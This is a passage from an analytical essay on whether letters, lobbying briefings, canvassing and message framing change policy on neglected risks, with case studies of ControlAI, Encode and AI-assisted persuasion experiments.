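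Michigan has about 10 million people and the United States about 340 million, so this method would give 17,000 × 34 × 2, or about 1.2 million messages. Dickens's figure is almost twice that. His two medians would fit a starting state of about five million people, half the population of Michigan. The choice of "medium-sized" state therefore affects the estimate as much as the doubling for Congress does.

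Dickens thought the two experiments supported scaling the number of messages by population, because Michigan has about seven times as many people as New Hampshire and its campaign used about seven times as many messages per legislator. The match is probably a coincidence. Whether a letter stands out should depend on how many people each legislator represents, and members of Michigan's lower house each represent about thirty times as many people as their counterparts in New Hampshire. The organisers also chose how many messages to send, so neither experiment established how many were necessary.

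The formula only multiplies and divides, so the effect of changing one assumption is easy to calculate. The estimates below adjust Dickens's medians in proportion, and the two rows about calls treat the Michigan trial as the basis of the model.

| Change to one assumption | Messages per changed outcome, Michigan | Messages per changed outcome, Congress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,000 | 2.2 million |
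| Messages are half as effective | 34,000 | 4.4 million |
| A small shift changes the result twice as often | 8,500 | 1.1 million |
| The 12 points took 40 calls, not 22 | 31,000 | 4 million |
| The first call did all the work | 800 | 100,000 |
| Congress needs no extra allowance beyond its population | 17,000 | 1.1 million |
| Congress needs an allowance of ten, not two | 17,000 | 11 million |

The row about the first call matters most for somebody deciding whether to write. If an office that has heard nothing pays attention to a single call, a campaign should spread its callers over as many legislators as possible, because the thousandth letter to the same senator is wasted. If offices respond only to volume, the campaign should concentrate its callers on a few members. The experiments can't rule out either strategy for Congress.

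Dickens also reports means, which are lower than the medians: 15,000 messages for Michigan and 1.9 million for Congress. They are lower, even though the model allows for very large numbers, because he averaged the chance of success per message and then inverted the result. Suppose a changed outcome is equally likely to take 10,000 messages or 100,000. The average number of messages is 55,000, but the average chance per message is about 1 in 18,000, because the optimistic possibility contributes ten times as much to it. For someone who wants to know what one more message achieves on average, 18,000 is the right figure. Greater uncertainty can therefore make sending messages look better, which Dickens found perverse.

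His mean estimate is that a campaign of 19,000 messages has about a 1% chance of changing a vote in Congress. He warned against extrapolating from this to conclude that a campaign of two million messages would be certain to succeed.

Dickens then valued the volunteers' time, which gave a median cost per changed outcome of $440,000 in Michigan, $3.1 million in California and $58 million in Congress. That is about $26 a message, assuming that people write their own letters and earn more than average, as he expected his readers to. Signing a form letter takes about a tenth of the time, so form letters would cost less per changed outcome if they were more than a tenth as effective. Dickens thought he would pay $58 million for a federal version of California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, but did not find the choice obvious. He was only weakly to moderately confident in his favourable view of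 messaging campaigns, and guessed that some other form of political work was probably better.

The formula's price covers only the final vote. It leaves out drafting the bill, finding a sponsor and getting the bill through committee, which may be most of the work for a neglected risk.

If the driver writes to her representative and both her senators about a bill that is coming to a vote, she has about one chance in 700,000 of changing the result, by Dickens's median estimate. Those are good odds by the standard of Omid's calculations, in which a one-in-a-billion chance of delaying a catastrophe by a day was worth a five-minute call. At one chance in 2.2 million per message, a call would meet that standard if the changed result had at least one chance in 450 of causing that delay, though nobody has data on that.

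Her odds are better in Columbus, Ohio's capital. Ohio has slightly more people than Michigan and a legislature of similar size, so the same model implies about 20,000 messages per changed outcome. Letters to her state representative and state senator would together have about one chance in 10,000 of changing an outcome. In either capital, this requires a bill on its way to a vote. Before then, her letters can at most help persuade someone to write one.

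## What have private briefings changed?

Until a bill exists, someone worried about a neglected risk can only try to persuade lawmakers to act, most obviously by asking for a meeting. Researchers have seldom been able to test whether such meetings work, because lobbyists choose whom they talk to. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) found three lobbyists who were willing to talk to legislators chosen at random. The researchers ran four trials in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018 and found no sign that the lobbyists changed any legislator's public position.

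### Four trials with three lobbyists

The trial closest to a private briefing took place in the lower house of a Southern state. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran who wanted the state to pass bills that helped veterans. He was an amateur but well connected, having interned in the legislature, attended meetings of its Veterans' Caucus and interviewed legislators on a public-access television show. The researchers picked 24 legislators at random for him to lobby, and four of 16 pending bills to discuss with each. He visited their offices to explain what the bills would do, and saw 22 of the 24. The researchers then counted the bills' cosponsors.

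Legislators cosponsored the bill in 13 of the 96 cases (13.5%) where he was supposed to brief them on it. The rate was 16.3% where nobody had briefed the legislator, so about 16 of the 96 cases would probably have ended in cosponsorship without him.

The other three trials concerned money for colleges in a Northern state, where legislators are well paid and sit all year. One college's lobbyist emailed 210 legislators and asked them to tweet their support for two items in the state budget. For one of the two items, chosen at random, each legislator also got a page of research showing, for example, that the state had funded only half of the previous year's applications for building grants. Legislators tweeted about three of the items they had research on and six of the items they didn't. The lobbyist tried again the next year, by post as well as email, and legislators tweeted about five items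 with research and seven without. In the last trial, the president of an association of colleges emailed roughly half of 196 legislators about student aid, and none of the 196 tweeted.

These three trials are a poor guide to what a meeting can do. Staff can ignore an email, and a quiet word in committee may help a lobbyist more than a tweet. The trials also recorded too few tweets to detect a modest effect. In the first college trial, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of four percentage points to a rise of one. Even a one-point rise would be sizeable, because only 2.9% tweeted without the research.

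Camp and colleagues also mention a trial by Yan, in which a phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill. Yan found some evidence that calls from constituents made them more likely to support it.

### The same facts from a member of staff

A second person in the veterans trial, who worked for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus and had no party role, took the same information to 29 other legislators and met 25 of them. They cosponsored 26.7% of the bills assigned to him, over ten percentage points more than legislators nobody had briefed. Camp and colleagues concluded that policy information can change what legislators do, but that legislators are cautious when a lobbyist brings it.

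The raw figure makes the staffer look more persuasive than he probably was. Some bills were already popular before the briefings, and by chance he gave more than his share of the briefings on two of them. Suppose 60% of legislators will cosponsor one bill with or without a briefing, and 5% will cosponsor another. Someone who mostly gives briefings on the first bill will seem persuasive even if the briefings change nobody's decision. The researchers corrected for this by comparing legislators' decisions on the same bill, and his estimated effect fell from 10.4 points to 4.0.

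| Who lobbied, and how | Support without the briefing or research | Support with it | Raw difference (points) | Adjusted difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran, in person | 16.3% | 13.5% | −2.8 | −1.2 (2.1) |
| Caucus staffer, in person | 16.3% | 26.7% | +10.4 | +4.0 (3.1) |
| College lobbyist, email | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.5 | −1.4 (1.4) |
| College lobbyist, email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | −1.0 | −0.9 (1.7) |
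| College association, email | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 (0) |

The standard error measures how far an estimate is typically off by chance, and the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. For the staffer, that range runs from a loss of two points to a gain of ten. So this trial alone does not establish that his briefings worked, or that he did better than the veteran. The conclusions in the paper's summary are stronger than its adjusted figures justify.

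An earlier trial makes the staffer's effect more believable. Zelizer had tested similar briefings by the same staffer in the same legislature a year before, and published the results in 2018. According to Camp and colleagues, cosponsorship rose by about five percentage points, which made a briefed legislator roughly 60% more likely to support a bill. The two trials produced similar estimates, but both involved the same staffer, the same legislature and a cause that few politicians want to be seen opposing.

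If the difference is real, it probably comes from trust. The staffer worked for the legislators and had no cause to promote. Campaigners aren't in that position, but they can brief people who are, as Akash did with congressional aides in 2023. A convinced aide can repeat the argument to a lawmaker with more credibility than the campaigner had. Neither trial tested whether information passed on this way has the same effect.

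### Dinner, and the word "donor"

Where the conversation takes place may matter too. Grose and three colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2022, in which lobbyists spoke to legislators' staff about an item in an education budget. As Camp and colleagues summarise it, lobbying raised legislators' public support for the item by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner, but not when they met in the capitol building. A dinner gives the lobbyist more time and fewer interruptions, and the staffer a meal, so it is hard to say which of these helped. García Martínez's 45-minute briefings for ControlAI resemble the office meetings more than the dinners.

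A private briefing can happen only if an office agrees to a meeting. In *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*, Kalla and Broockman tested whether offices are more likely to agree when they are told that the visitors are campaign donors. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted members of the US House to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. It sought meetings with 191 offices, all belonging to one party. In each district, about a dozen of its supporters who had donated to political campaigns agreed to attend, and the group emailed the representative's office to ask for half an hour. It told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were "local campaign donors", and told the rest that they were "local constituents". Both descriptions were true, and neither email named the visitors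 or the recipients of their donations.

The representative or the chief of staff met 12.5% of the groups described as donors (about eight of 64) and 2.4% of those described as constituents (about three of 127). The numbers are small, but chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Including meetings with the next most senior staff raises the figures to about 19% and 6%.

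Kalla and Broockman cautioned that access is not influence, and they did not test whether the donors won more cosponsors. Their results also give the bus driver in Dayton some hope of a meeting. Offices offered some kind of meeting to 43% of the groups described as constituents, compared with 48% of those described as donors. About three in ten of the constituent groups saw somebody who worked on policy, usually a legislative assistant or a district director. The driver would need to bring some neighbours, since these offices were replying to a national organisation that had a dozen people ready to come. On these figures, her group would have about one chance in 40 of seeing the representative or the chief of staff.

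### One meeting, or ten years of them

These trials measured the effect of one or two contacts, but much of a professional lobbyist's value may come from having known the same people for years. The college trials allow a small test of repetition, because 180 legislators took part in both years. Those who got no research on an item in either year tweeted in support of it 2.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for those who got it in one year and 1.2% for those who got it in both, which was a single tweet. Even a larger sample would not measure the effect of a long relationship, because these legislators got at most two mailings, a year apart.

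The veteran's long-standing relationships in the legislature probably helped him get into 22 of 24 offices, but they didn't win him cosponsors. Legislators in the control group presumably knew him just as well, though, so the trial can't measure the effect of those relationships. It shows only that one more briefing from someone legislators already knew added little.

The college lobbyist also kept a handful of party leaders out of the first trial because he considered them too important to risk not reaching, so its results don't cover them.

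The trials' timing is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in neglected risks. All four began after the bills were written, and Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter more when a legislature is deciding what to put in a bill or whether to have one. Work on a neglected risk is nearly always at that early stage. The trials are good evidence that a briefing rarely adds one more cosponsor to an ordinary bill, but much weaker evidence about whether it can help find the first sponsor for an unfamiliar one.

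### ControlAI's signatures

The best evidence on briefings about extinction is ControlAI's record in Britain, which is unusually well documented but has no control group. No researcher has randomly assigned such briefings. lgonza reported that 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026, sixteen months after the group started approaching them. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three advisers held just over 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office.

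The share of politicians who signed after a briefing also seems to have risen, from one in three in García Martínez's account of May 2025 to about 48.5% a year later. The later figure covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign and leaves out those who signed without a meeting, so the two may not be comparable. Time alone would also push the figure up, because a member who was briefed in April and signed in November counts as a signatory only in the later figure. Some of the increase is probably real, since members found it easier to sign once colleagues had done so.

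At a rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce at most about 78 signatures. The remaining 45 or so must have come from people who signed by email or who agreed before the meeting.

ControlAI can take credit for most of the signatures, because politicians rarely sign a campaign's statement unless asked. According to lgonza, when ControlAI began, the US congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. It is harder to know whether the briefings changed anybody's mind. Politicians who accept a meeting about the dangers of AI are more likely than others to be worried already, and more than nine in ten British parliamentarians have not signed.

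A more demanding request in September 2026 showed more clearly how much the signatures were worth. Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher who supports ControlAI, introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had written to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. ControlAI published the letter.

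The original statement only asked the government to keep a promise, and endorsing a ban is a much bigger step. If most of the 70 were among the 93 who had signed at Westminster, a majority of those signatories were willing to go further, which would be hard to explain as politeness to a visitor.

The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law but seldom leads to the law being passed. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November.

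The House of Lords also held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* claims that the group "sparked" both. That is plausible, since dozens of peers had signed by then and any of them could ask for a debate. But AI was in the news every week, and peers often debate what is in the news. A minister has to reply in public to a Lords debate, but the debate doesn't commit the government to anything.

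### What happened to the shutdown clause

ControlAI's most concrete achievement in Parliament was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, called new clause 12 (NC12). Sobel wrote it with ControlAI's input and tabled it on 18 March 2026, and 11 other MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru added their names.

Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the text of NC12, which would have allowed ministers to take powers to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. An emergency required an AI system to be causing or contributing to a security failure that posed a "catastrophic risk". This meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. Data centres would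 have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it. A minister who ordered a shutdown would have had to explain it to Parliament within seven days, and operators could have gone to the High Court. The government would also have had to report every six months on what might cause such an emergency, including "superintelligent AI". According to lgonza, no proposed British legislation had previously treated superintelligence as a threat to national security.

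The House of Commons debated the clause on 16 June. Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, supported it, arguing that a government must be able to switch such systems off (Hansard, 2026). The minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he recognised the concern but thought the Bill already dealt with it. The Bill would let ministers give orders to regulated organisations when a compromised network threatened national security, including orders to stop using an AI model and isolate it. Sobel asked for a meeting to discuss the matter further.

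MPs never voted on NC12, Sobel's new clause, and the Bill left the Commons without it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments they did vote on. The government defeated all three, the closest by 246 votes to 162, so Sobel would almost certainly have lost a vote too.

Members of the Lords took up the idea, and Fadilpašić's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (2026) reported their demand in early September. The government rejected it within days. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying a BBC story, reported the government's reasoning that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available or was developed elsewhere.

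Then, on 19 October, the government tabled its own AI amendment to the same Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to find out how cyber security incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring, with further rules to follow after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argued that it went much further and would let ministers inspect any AI company in the world, make it test its model and punish it for refusing, if an organisation such as an energy company depended on that model. Smith opposed the amendment and complained that Parliament would have hardly any time to examine it, so Smith had a reason to stress how broad it was.

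If Smith is right, the government rejected ControlAI's clause in June but by October was asking for the power to order tests of AI models. The briefings may have contributed to this change. NC12 had led MPs to discuss AI emergencies as part of this Bill, and the peers' demand brought the subject back just before the government acted.

But ministers had other reasons to act. In the June debate, Ward pointed out that an Anthropic model called Mythos had found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that the US government had just stopped people outside America from using newer Anthropic models. A government that feared AI-assisted hacking might have wanted these powers even if ControlAI had never met an MP. ControlAI can fairly claim much of the credit for NC12's existence, but only people inside the department could say whether NC12 influenced the October amendment.

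### Canada and Washington

ControlAI has since used its British method in other countries. Andrea (2026), who works at ControlAI, reports that it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all countries combined by March 2026.

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months, and parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence followed. Andrea and a colleague testified, as did people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. ControlAI says its work led to the hearings. The witness list partly supports this, because a committee doesn't usually invite two people from a foreign campaign group it doesn't know. But Canadian members might have held hearings on AI anyway, in which case the briefings changed who spoke and what they spoke about.

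The American results so far consist mostly of meetings. lgonza reported that the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees had met 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices, in about nine months. ControlAI also says it has helped Americans send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. Far fewer people than that sent them, since an earlier count, which included Britain, was 160,000 messages from about 30,000 people. ControlAI does not list an American bill or hearing among its results. After a similar period in Britain it had dozens of signatures, but it was asking for less there than in America, where it wants Congress to support a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

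### Was ControlAI unusually efficient?

To put ControlAI's 125 signatures in context, lgonza compared it with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. The three most useful comparisons are with Zero Hour, which asks parliamentarians to support a climate and nature bill; the People's Pledge, which campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on membership of the European Union; and Results UK, an anti-poverty charity that has worked with parliamentarians for 40 years.

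One way to compare them is to divide the number of signatories by the amount of work that went into recruiting them:

signatories per adviser-year = signatories ÷ (advisers × years)

For ControlAI, this is 125 ÷ (3 × 1⅓), or about 31. The table uses the same formula for the other organisations, with lgonza's estimates of their staff. It also gives results for MPs alone, and for each organisation's entire staff.

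| Campaign | Signatories | Time | Advisers | Signatories per adviser-year | MPs only, per adviser-year | Signatories per year of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | 31 | about 12 | 6–10 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 | 17–35 | 3 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 | 17–29 | 15–22 |
| Results UK | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1.2–1.6 | not known | 0.4 |

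On the first measure, ControlAI is slightly ahead of the People's Pledge and in the middle of the range for Zero Hour, which has a range because lgonza could only estimate that it had one or two advisers. ControlAI gained signatories faster than Zero Hour, at about 94 a year compared with 45. But these figures don't show that ControlAI achieved more per adviser.

ControlAI falls behind both if only MPs are counted. About half of its 93 Westminster signatories were MPs, and a quarter of its total came from the devolved legislatures. The People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs in less time. The number of MPs matters because they decide which laws pass the Commons and have to worry about voters and party whips when they sign something.

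ControlAI had the harder subject, however. The People's Pledge started with 61% of the public already in favour of a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and more than 75,000 people have registered as supporters. Neither campaign had to explain its subject to MPs. If lgonza is right that hardly any politicians had heard of superintelligence in 2024, twelve MPs per adviser-year may be more impressive than 20 or 30 for a familiar cause, though nobody knows how much to allow for the difference.

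Counting only the advisers also leaves out much of the work. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees, some of whom ran its public campaign and never met a politician. Emails from the campaign's subscribers won a few of the signatures and may have made other members more willing to take a meeting. Dividing the signatures by the three advisers therefore overstates what each person achieved, though dividing by all the staff would understate it, since some were working on other countries. A similar problem affects Zero Hour, whose staff of about 15 were mostly volunteers.

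The campaigns also asked for different things. Results UK counts members of all-party parliamentary groups, which are informal clubs for MPs and peers who share an interest. Joining one doesn't commit a member to any policy. Results UK also spends its time maintaining existing relationships, so a low rate of new names doesn't mean it is failing. Zero Hour's supporters back a particular bill. ControlAI's statement didn't ask for that, but the September letter did, so the letter is a fairer comparison. If ControlAI still had three advisers by then, 70 signatures in 21 months would be about 13 per adviser-year, well below Zero Hour's range.

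lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclosed this and published their figures, which is why anyone can redo the sums. It may still have affected how they judged the difficulty of each campaign's request. They also concluded that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to prevent extinction from superintelligence. Signatures can't establish that, because nobody knows how many it takes to change a law, or whether the law would work. By lgonza's own account, the People's Pledge achieved more than ControlAI has, because it contributed to a change in Britain's constitution.

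### Encode and the state laws

Unlike ControlAI, Encode, a small American advocacy group, has helped to pass laws. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, as a network of student volunteers. The volunteers were energetic but struggled to get results, so Encode began to bring together people who already had a stake in AI policy. Its allies have included conservative family groups, mothers whose children died after using AI companions, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers.

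Encode was one of the official backers of SB 1047, the California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Revanur thinks the veto made the next law possible. The bill gave Encode a working relationship with its author, Senator Scott Wiener, and got legislators used to the idea of regulating the most advanced AI. It also led the governor to appoint a panel of experts, whose proposals on transparency and whistleblower protection became the core of SB 53, the milder law California passed in 2025. Encode also campaigned for New York's RAISE Act, and it belongs to the coalition that has so far stopped Congress from overriding state AI laws.

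Encode worked with the same legislators for years, and much of that work took place while they were still deciding what a bill should say. The trials by Camp and colleagues could not test that kind of lobbying. But nobody can tell how things would have gone without Encode. Wiener in California, and Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes in New York, were determined to pass these laws and might have managed it with other allies. The effort to override state laws may have failed as much because the companies and the White House could not agree on what they wanted instead as because of Encode's work. And because Encode combined private negotiation with a public coalition, its successes can't be attributed to meetings alone.

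Revanur does not claim that the laws themselves changed much at first, since many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. She values the laws because they leave large states with officials who know how to regulate AI and could act quickly if the federal government doesn't, and because each law makes the next easier to pass. Illinois has since required outside audits, which California had not.

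SB 53 covers AI models that a company uses internally as well as those it releases. Revanur's most specific claim is that this provision is there because people who understood the risk took part in the negotiations. The provision has become more important as companies keep their most capable models to themselves. Drafts of the bill would show when the wording was added, but not who asked for it.

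## Does talking to ordinary people lead them to act, and does the message matter?

A campaigner who briefs officials is in a stronger position if voters are asking for the same thing. Finding those voters depends on the first two links in the Dayton bus driver's chain, in which a conversation persuades someone and that person then does something visible. Tests of both links on thousands of people suggest that the kind of conversation most likely to persuade someone may not be the kind most likely to get their signature.

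### Ten minutes on a doorstep

In 2015, canvassers in Miami knocked on voters' doors to talk about prejudice against transgender people. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied these visits in a field experiment, published as *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016). There was little sound evidence at the time that the method worked, because *Science* had recently retracted a celebrated study of similar conversations after Broockman and Kalla found serious irregularities in it.

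Of 1,825 voters who had completed a survey beforehand, 501 came to the door. Canvassers talked to about half of them, chosen at random, about recycling, and to the rest for about ten minutes about transgender people. This let Broockman and Kalla compare two groups who were equally willing to answer the door. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked for the voter's opinion and did not criticise the answer. Then they asked about a time when other people had judged the voter for being different, and suggested that transgender people often feel the same way.

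Follow-up surveys found that the voters' prejudice had fallen by more than Americans' prejudice against gay people fell, on average, between 1998 and 2012. The drop was still there three months later. The voters also supported a law against discrimination more than before, even after hearing the arguments against it.

Larger trials found smaller effects. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman reported three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, about unauthorised immigrants, arguments alone had no effect. When canvassers also swapped personal stories with voters without passing judgement, attitudes became more favourable by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. If voters had started out evenly divided, that would leave about 53 in every 100 on the favourable side.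 The two later experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, found effects of 0.08 and 0.04.

The larger trials are the better guide for the driver. If her conversations worked as well as the ones about immigration, she would gain one supporter for about every 30 people she talked to.

### When contact changes nothing

Ordinary campaigning does worse than that. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. The experiments tested whether campaigns' letters, phone calls, door-knocking and advertisements changed which candidates people supported. The best estimate of the average effect in a general election was zero.

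This is compatible with the doorstep results, partly because the two sets of experiments measured different things. Most voters in a general election already know which party they will vote for, and a leaflet adds little to the party label. Campaign contact seemed to persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where party labels don't help them choose. Some early contact also worked in general elections when researchers measured the effect straight away, but the effect had faded by election day.

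The method also matters. In the immigration trial, canvassers spoke face to face with both groups and made the same arguments, so the exchange of stories probably caused the difference in results. A typical campaign volunteer recites a script and moves on to the next house without exchanging stories.

Few people know what their party thinks about asteroid surveys or laboratory safety, so a neglected risk is more like a ballot measure than a presidential race, and persuasion should be easier. But the doorstep method asks people to draw on something that has happened to them, such as being unfairly judged, which nearly everyone has felt, and nobody has lived through a global catastrophe. The driver could ask a neighbour about a time when a computer made a decision about them that no human would reverse, but we can't tell from these trials whether that would work.

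*Views on AI Existential Risk* offers some more direct evidence.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, if companies develop it unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards, when 96% of respondents thought the risk should be a global priority. People who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most. This suggests that listeners don't automatically dismiss talk of extinction, but this audience had chosen to attend, and most of the public would not start at 50%. There was also no control group, and a survey taken around a single event can't show whether the change lasted or whether anyone wrote to Congress.

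Getting people to act on what they already believe may be easier than changing their beliefs. In New Haven in 1998, the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that a short visit from a canvasser raised voter turnout by about nine percentage points among the people it reached.

### From agreeing to signing

The largest recent experiments on whether changing people's beliefs leads them to act used AI models as the persuaders. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of 14,779 UK adults. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. An AI model then spent about seven minutes trying to persuade some participants to sign, while a control group chatted with a model about a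 neutral topic.

Everyone then had a chance to sign the petition, which meant going to a separate website, entering their name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only those who finished signing. Persuasion raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found that these effects were as large as or larger than many of the effects in those experiments, including some from face-to-face canvassing.

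The effects were less impressive when acting took money or effort. In the first study, participants could give part of a small bonus payment to the organisation, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI gave 8 pence more. Participants could also raise money for it by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the AI made 2.3 more clicks than the control group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty. Ringing a senator's office takes more effort and nerve than any of these.

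Hackenburg and colleagues also tested eight sets of instructions for the AI in their second study. One told it to supply facts about the issue, and others told it to stir emotions, help the person plan when and how to act, or begin with a small commitment and build up. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions, but it produced the smallest rise in signatures, 16.2 points. Planning produced a rise of 21.2 points, and a version that could combine all the techniques produced 23.7. In the first study, instructions to use facts changed opinions nearly three times as much as other instructions did, but the effect on signatures was almost the same.

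Across the two studies, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, both indistinguishable from zero. But with only eight versions of the AI in one study and 15 in the other, these correlations are limited evidence. With eight versions, even a correlation of 0.6 would not have been statistically significant. The correlations also compare versions rather than individual people, so someone whose opinion changed may still have been more likely to sign than someone whose opinion didn't. Facts came last but still produced a good many signatures.

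A further analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues helps explain the pattern. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. The analysis was not planned as a main test, but it fits the old distinction between persuasion and mobilisation. A driver with a sceptical neighbour and a worried one might therefore explain the danger to the first and ask the second to write a letter.

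### What changes when the listener is a friend

If the driver's conversations worked as well as those in the second study, talking to ten people would produce about two extra signatures, but there are several reasons to expect fewer.

Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, so the participants had a reason to listen for seven minutes. A coworker in a break room can change the subject or look at a phone. The researchers suspect that getting people's attention is a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique. ControlAI's experience is consistent with this, since only about 2% of its subscribers act on a typical request, even though they were interested enough to sign up.

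The participants also had the petition in front of them as soon as the conversation ended, whereas a friend who says "send me the link" has to remember to open it later. The driver can copy this part of the experiment by having the page ready on her phone. She will find it harder to match an AI model's knowledge of eight different causes, but that may matter less than she fears if facts win few extra signatures.

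Friendship could also make her more effective than a machine. Her friends trust her, and she can ask a week later whether they wrote to their representative. But some may sign a petition only to please her. Their signatures count as much as any others, but they are weak evidence that those friends will do anything harder, such as attend a meeting or change their vote. None of the experiments described here tested unpaid conversations between people who knew each other, so the size of these effects is a guess.

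### Which danger to mention first

Even willing listeners may respond differently to a warning about jobs than to one about extinction. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Respondents found the messages about jobs most compelling, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last.

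This method gives a clear ranking because people can't call every message important. But it measures only how the messages compare, so one of the 18 would have come last even if all of them would have led someone to call Congress. Nobody in the test had to sign or send anything. The result for weapons of mass destruction complicates the idea that people turn away from messages about mass death, though Trippenbach and colleagues thought current fears about security had probably raised its score.

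People are not always good judges of which messages will move them. Ganga Shreedhar and two colleagues worked with Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, on a field experiment that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. According to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), earlier focus groups had preferred polite invitations to a local talk, but urgent instructions to come got a better response. Pictures of damage such as flooding also worked better than pictures of protests. People who click on an advertisement may not attend the talk, but the mismatch with the focus groups is a reason to be careful with any test that asks people which message they find most compelling.

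Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI. The entrepreneur's essay discussed earlier, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports the scores on an index of willingness to act:

| Harm | Score, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
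| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

No text makes every reader willing to act, so environmental harm almost certainly scored 100 because it performed best, and the other harms were scored relative to it. Extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on it, or that it moved people a seventh as much as environmental harm did. Such an index can make small differences look large. If willingness to act ranged only from 30% for one harm to 36% for another, the index could still put them near opposite ends of its scale.

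More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Measuring signatures makes the trial more informative than one that only asks about intentions, but the overall figure doesn't show whether people who had read about extinction signed less often. The trial may also have been too small to detect modest differences. Social Change Lab planned to divide participants into eight groups in an earlier funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If it kept that design, each group had about 430 people, and two groups' signing rates would have to differ by about six percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

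Extinction came last in both tests, which used different methods in different countries, so its low ranking is more believable than if it came from one test alone. There is less agreement about what works best. Jobs came first in America but well behind the environment in Britain, though the American test did not include the environment as a theme. The order changes again when researchers ask about worry instead of action. Research by Social Change Lab, seen by Transformer early in 2026, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. Travis M. ranked 16 worries in *What's scaring people about AI?* and found misinformation, scams and authoritarian control at the top.

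Travis M.'s participants also worried much more about AI's effects on society than about its effects on them personally. Only 2.4% were more worried about themselves. Campaigners therefore may not need to show each listener a personal threat, although people who worry about society won't necessarily act on that worry.

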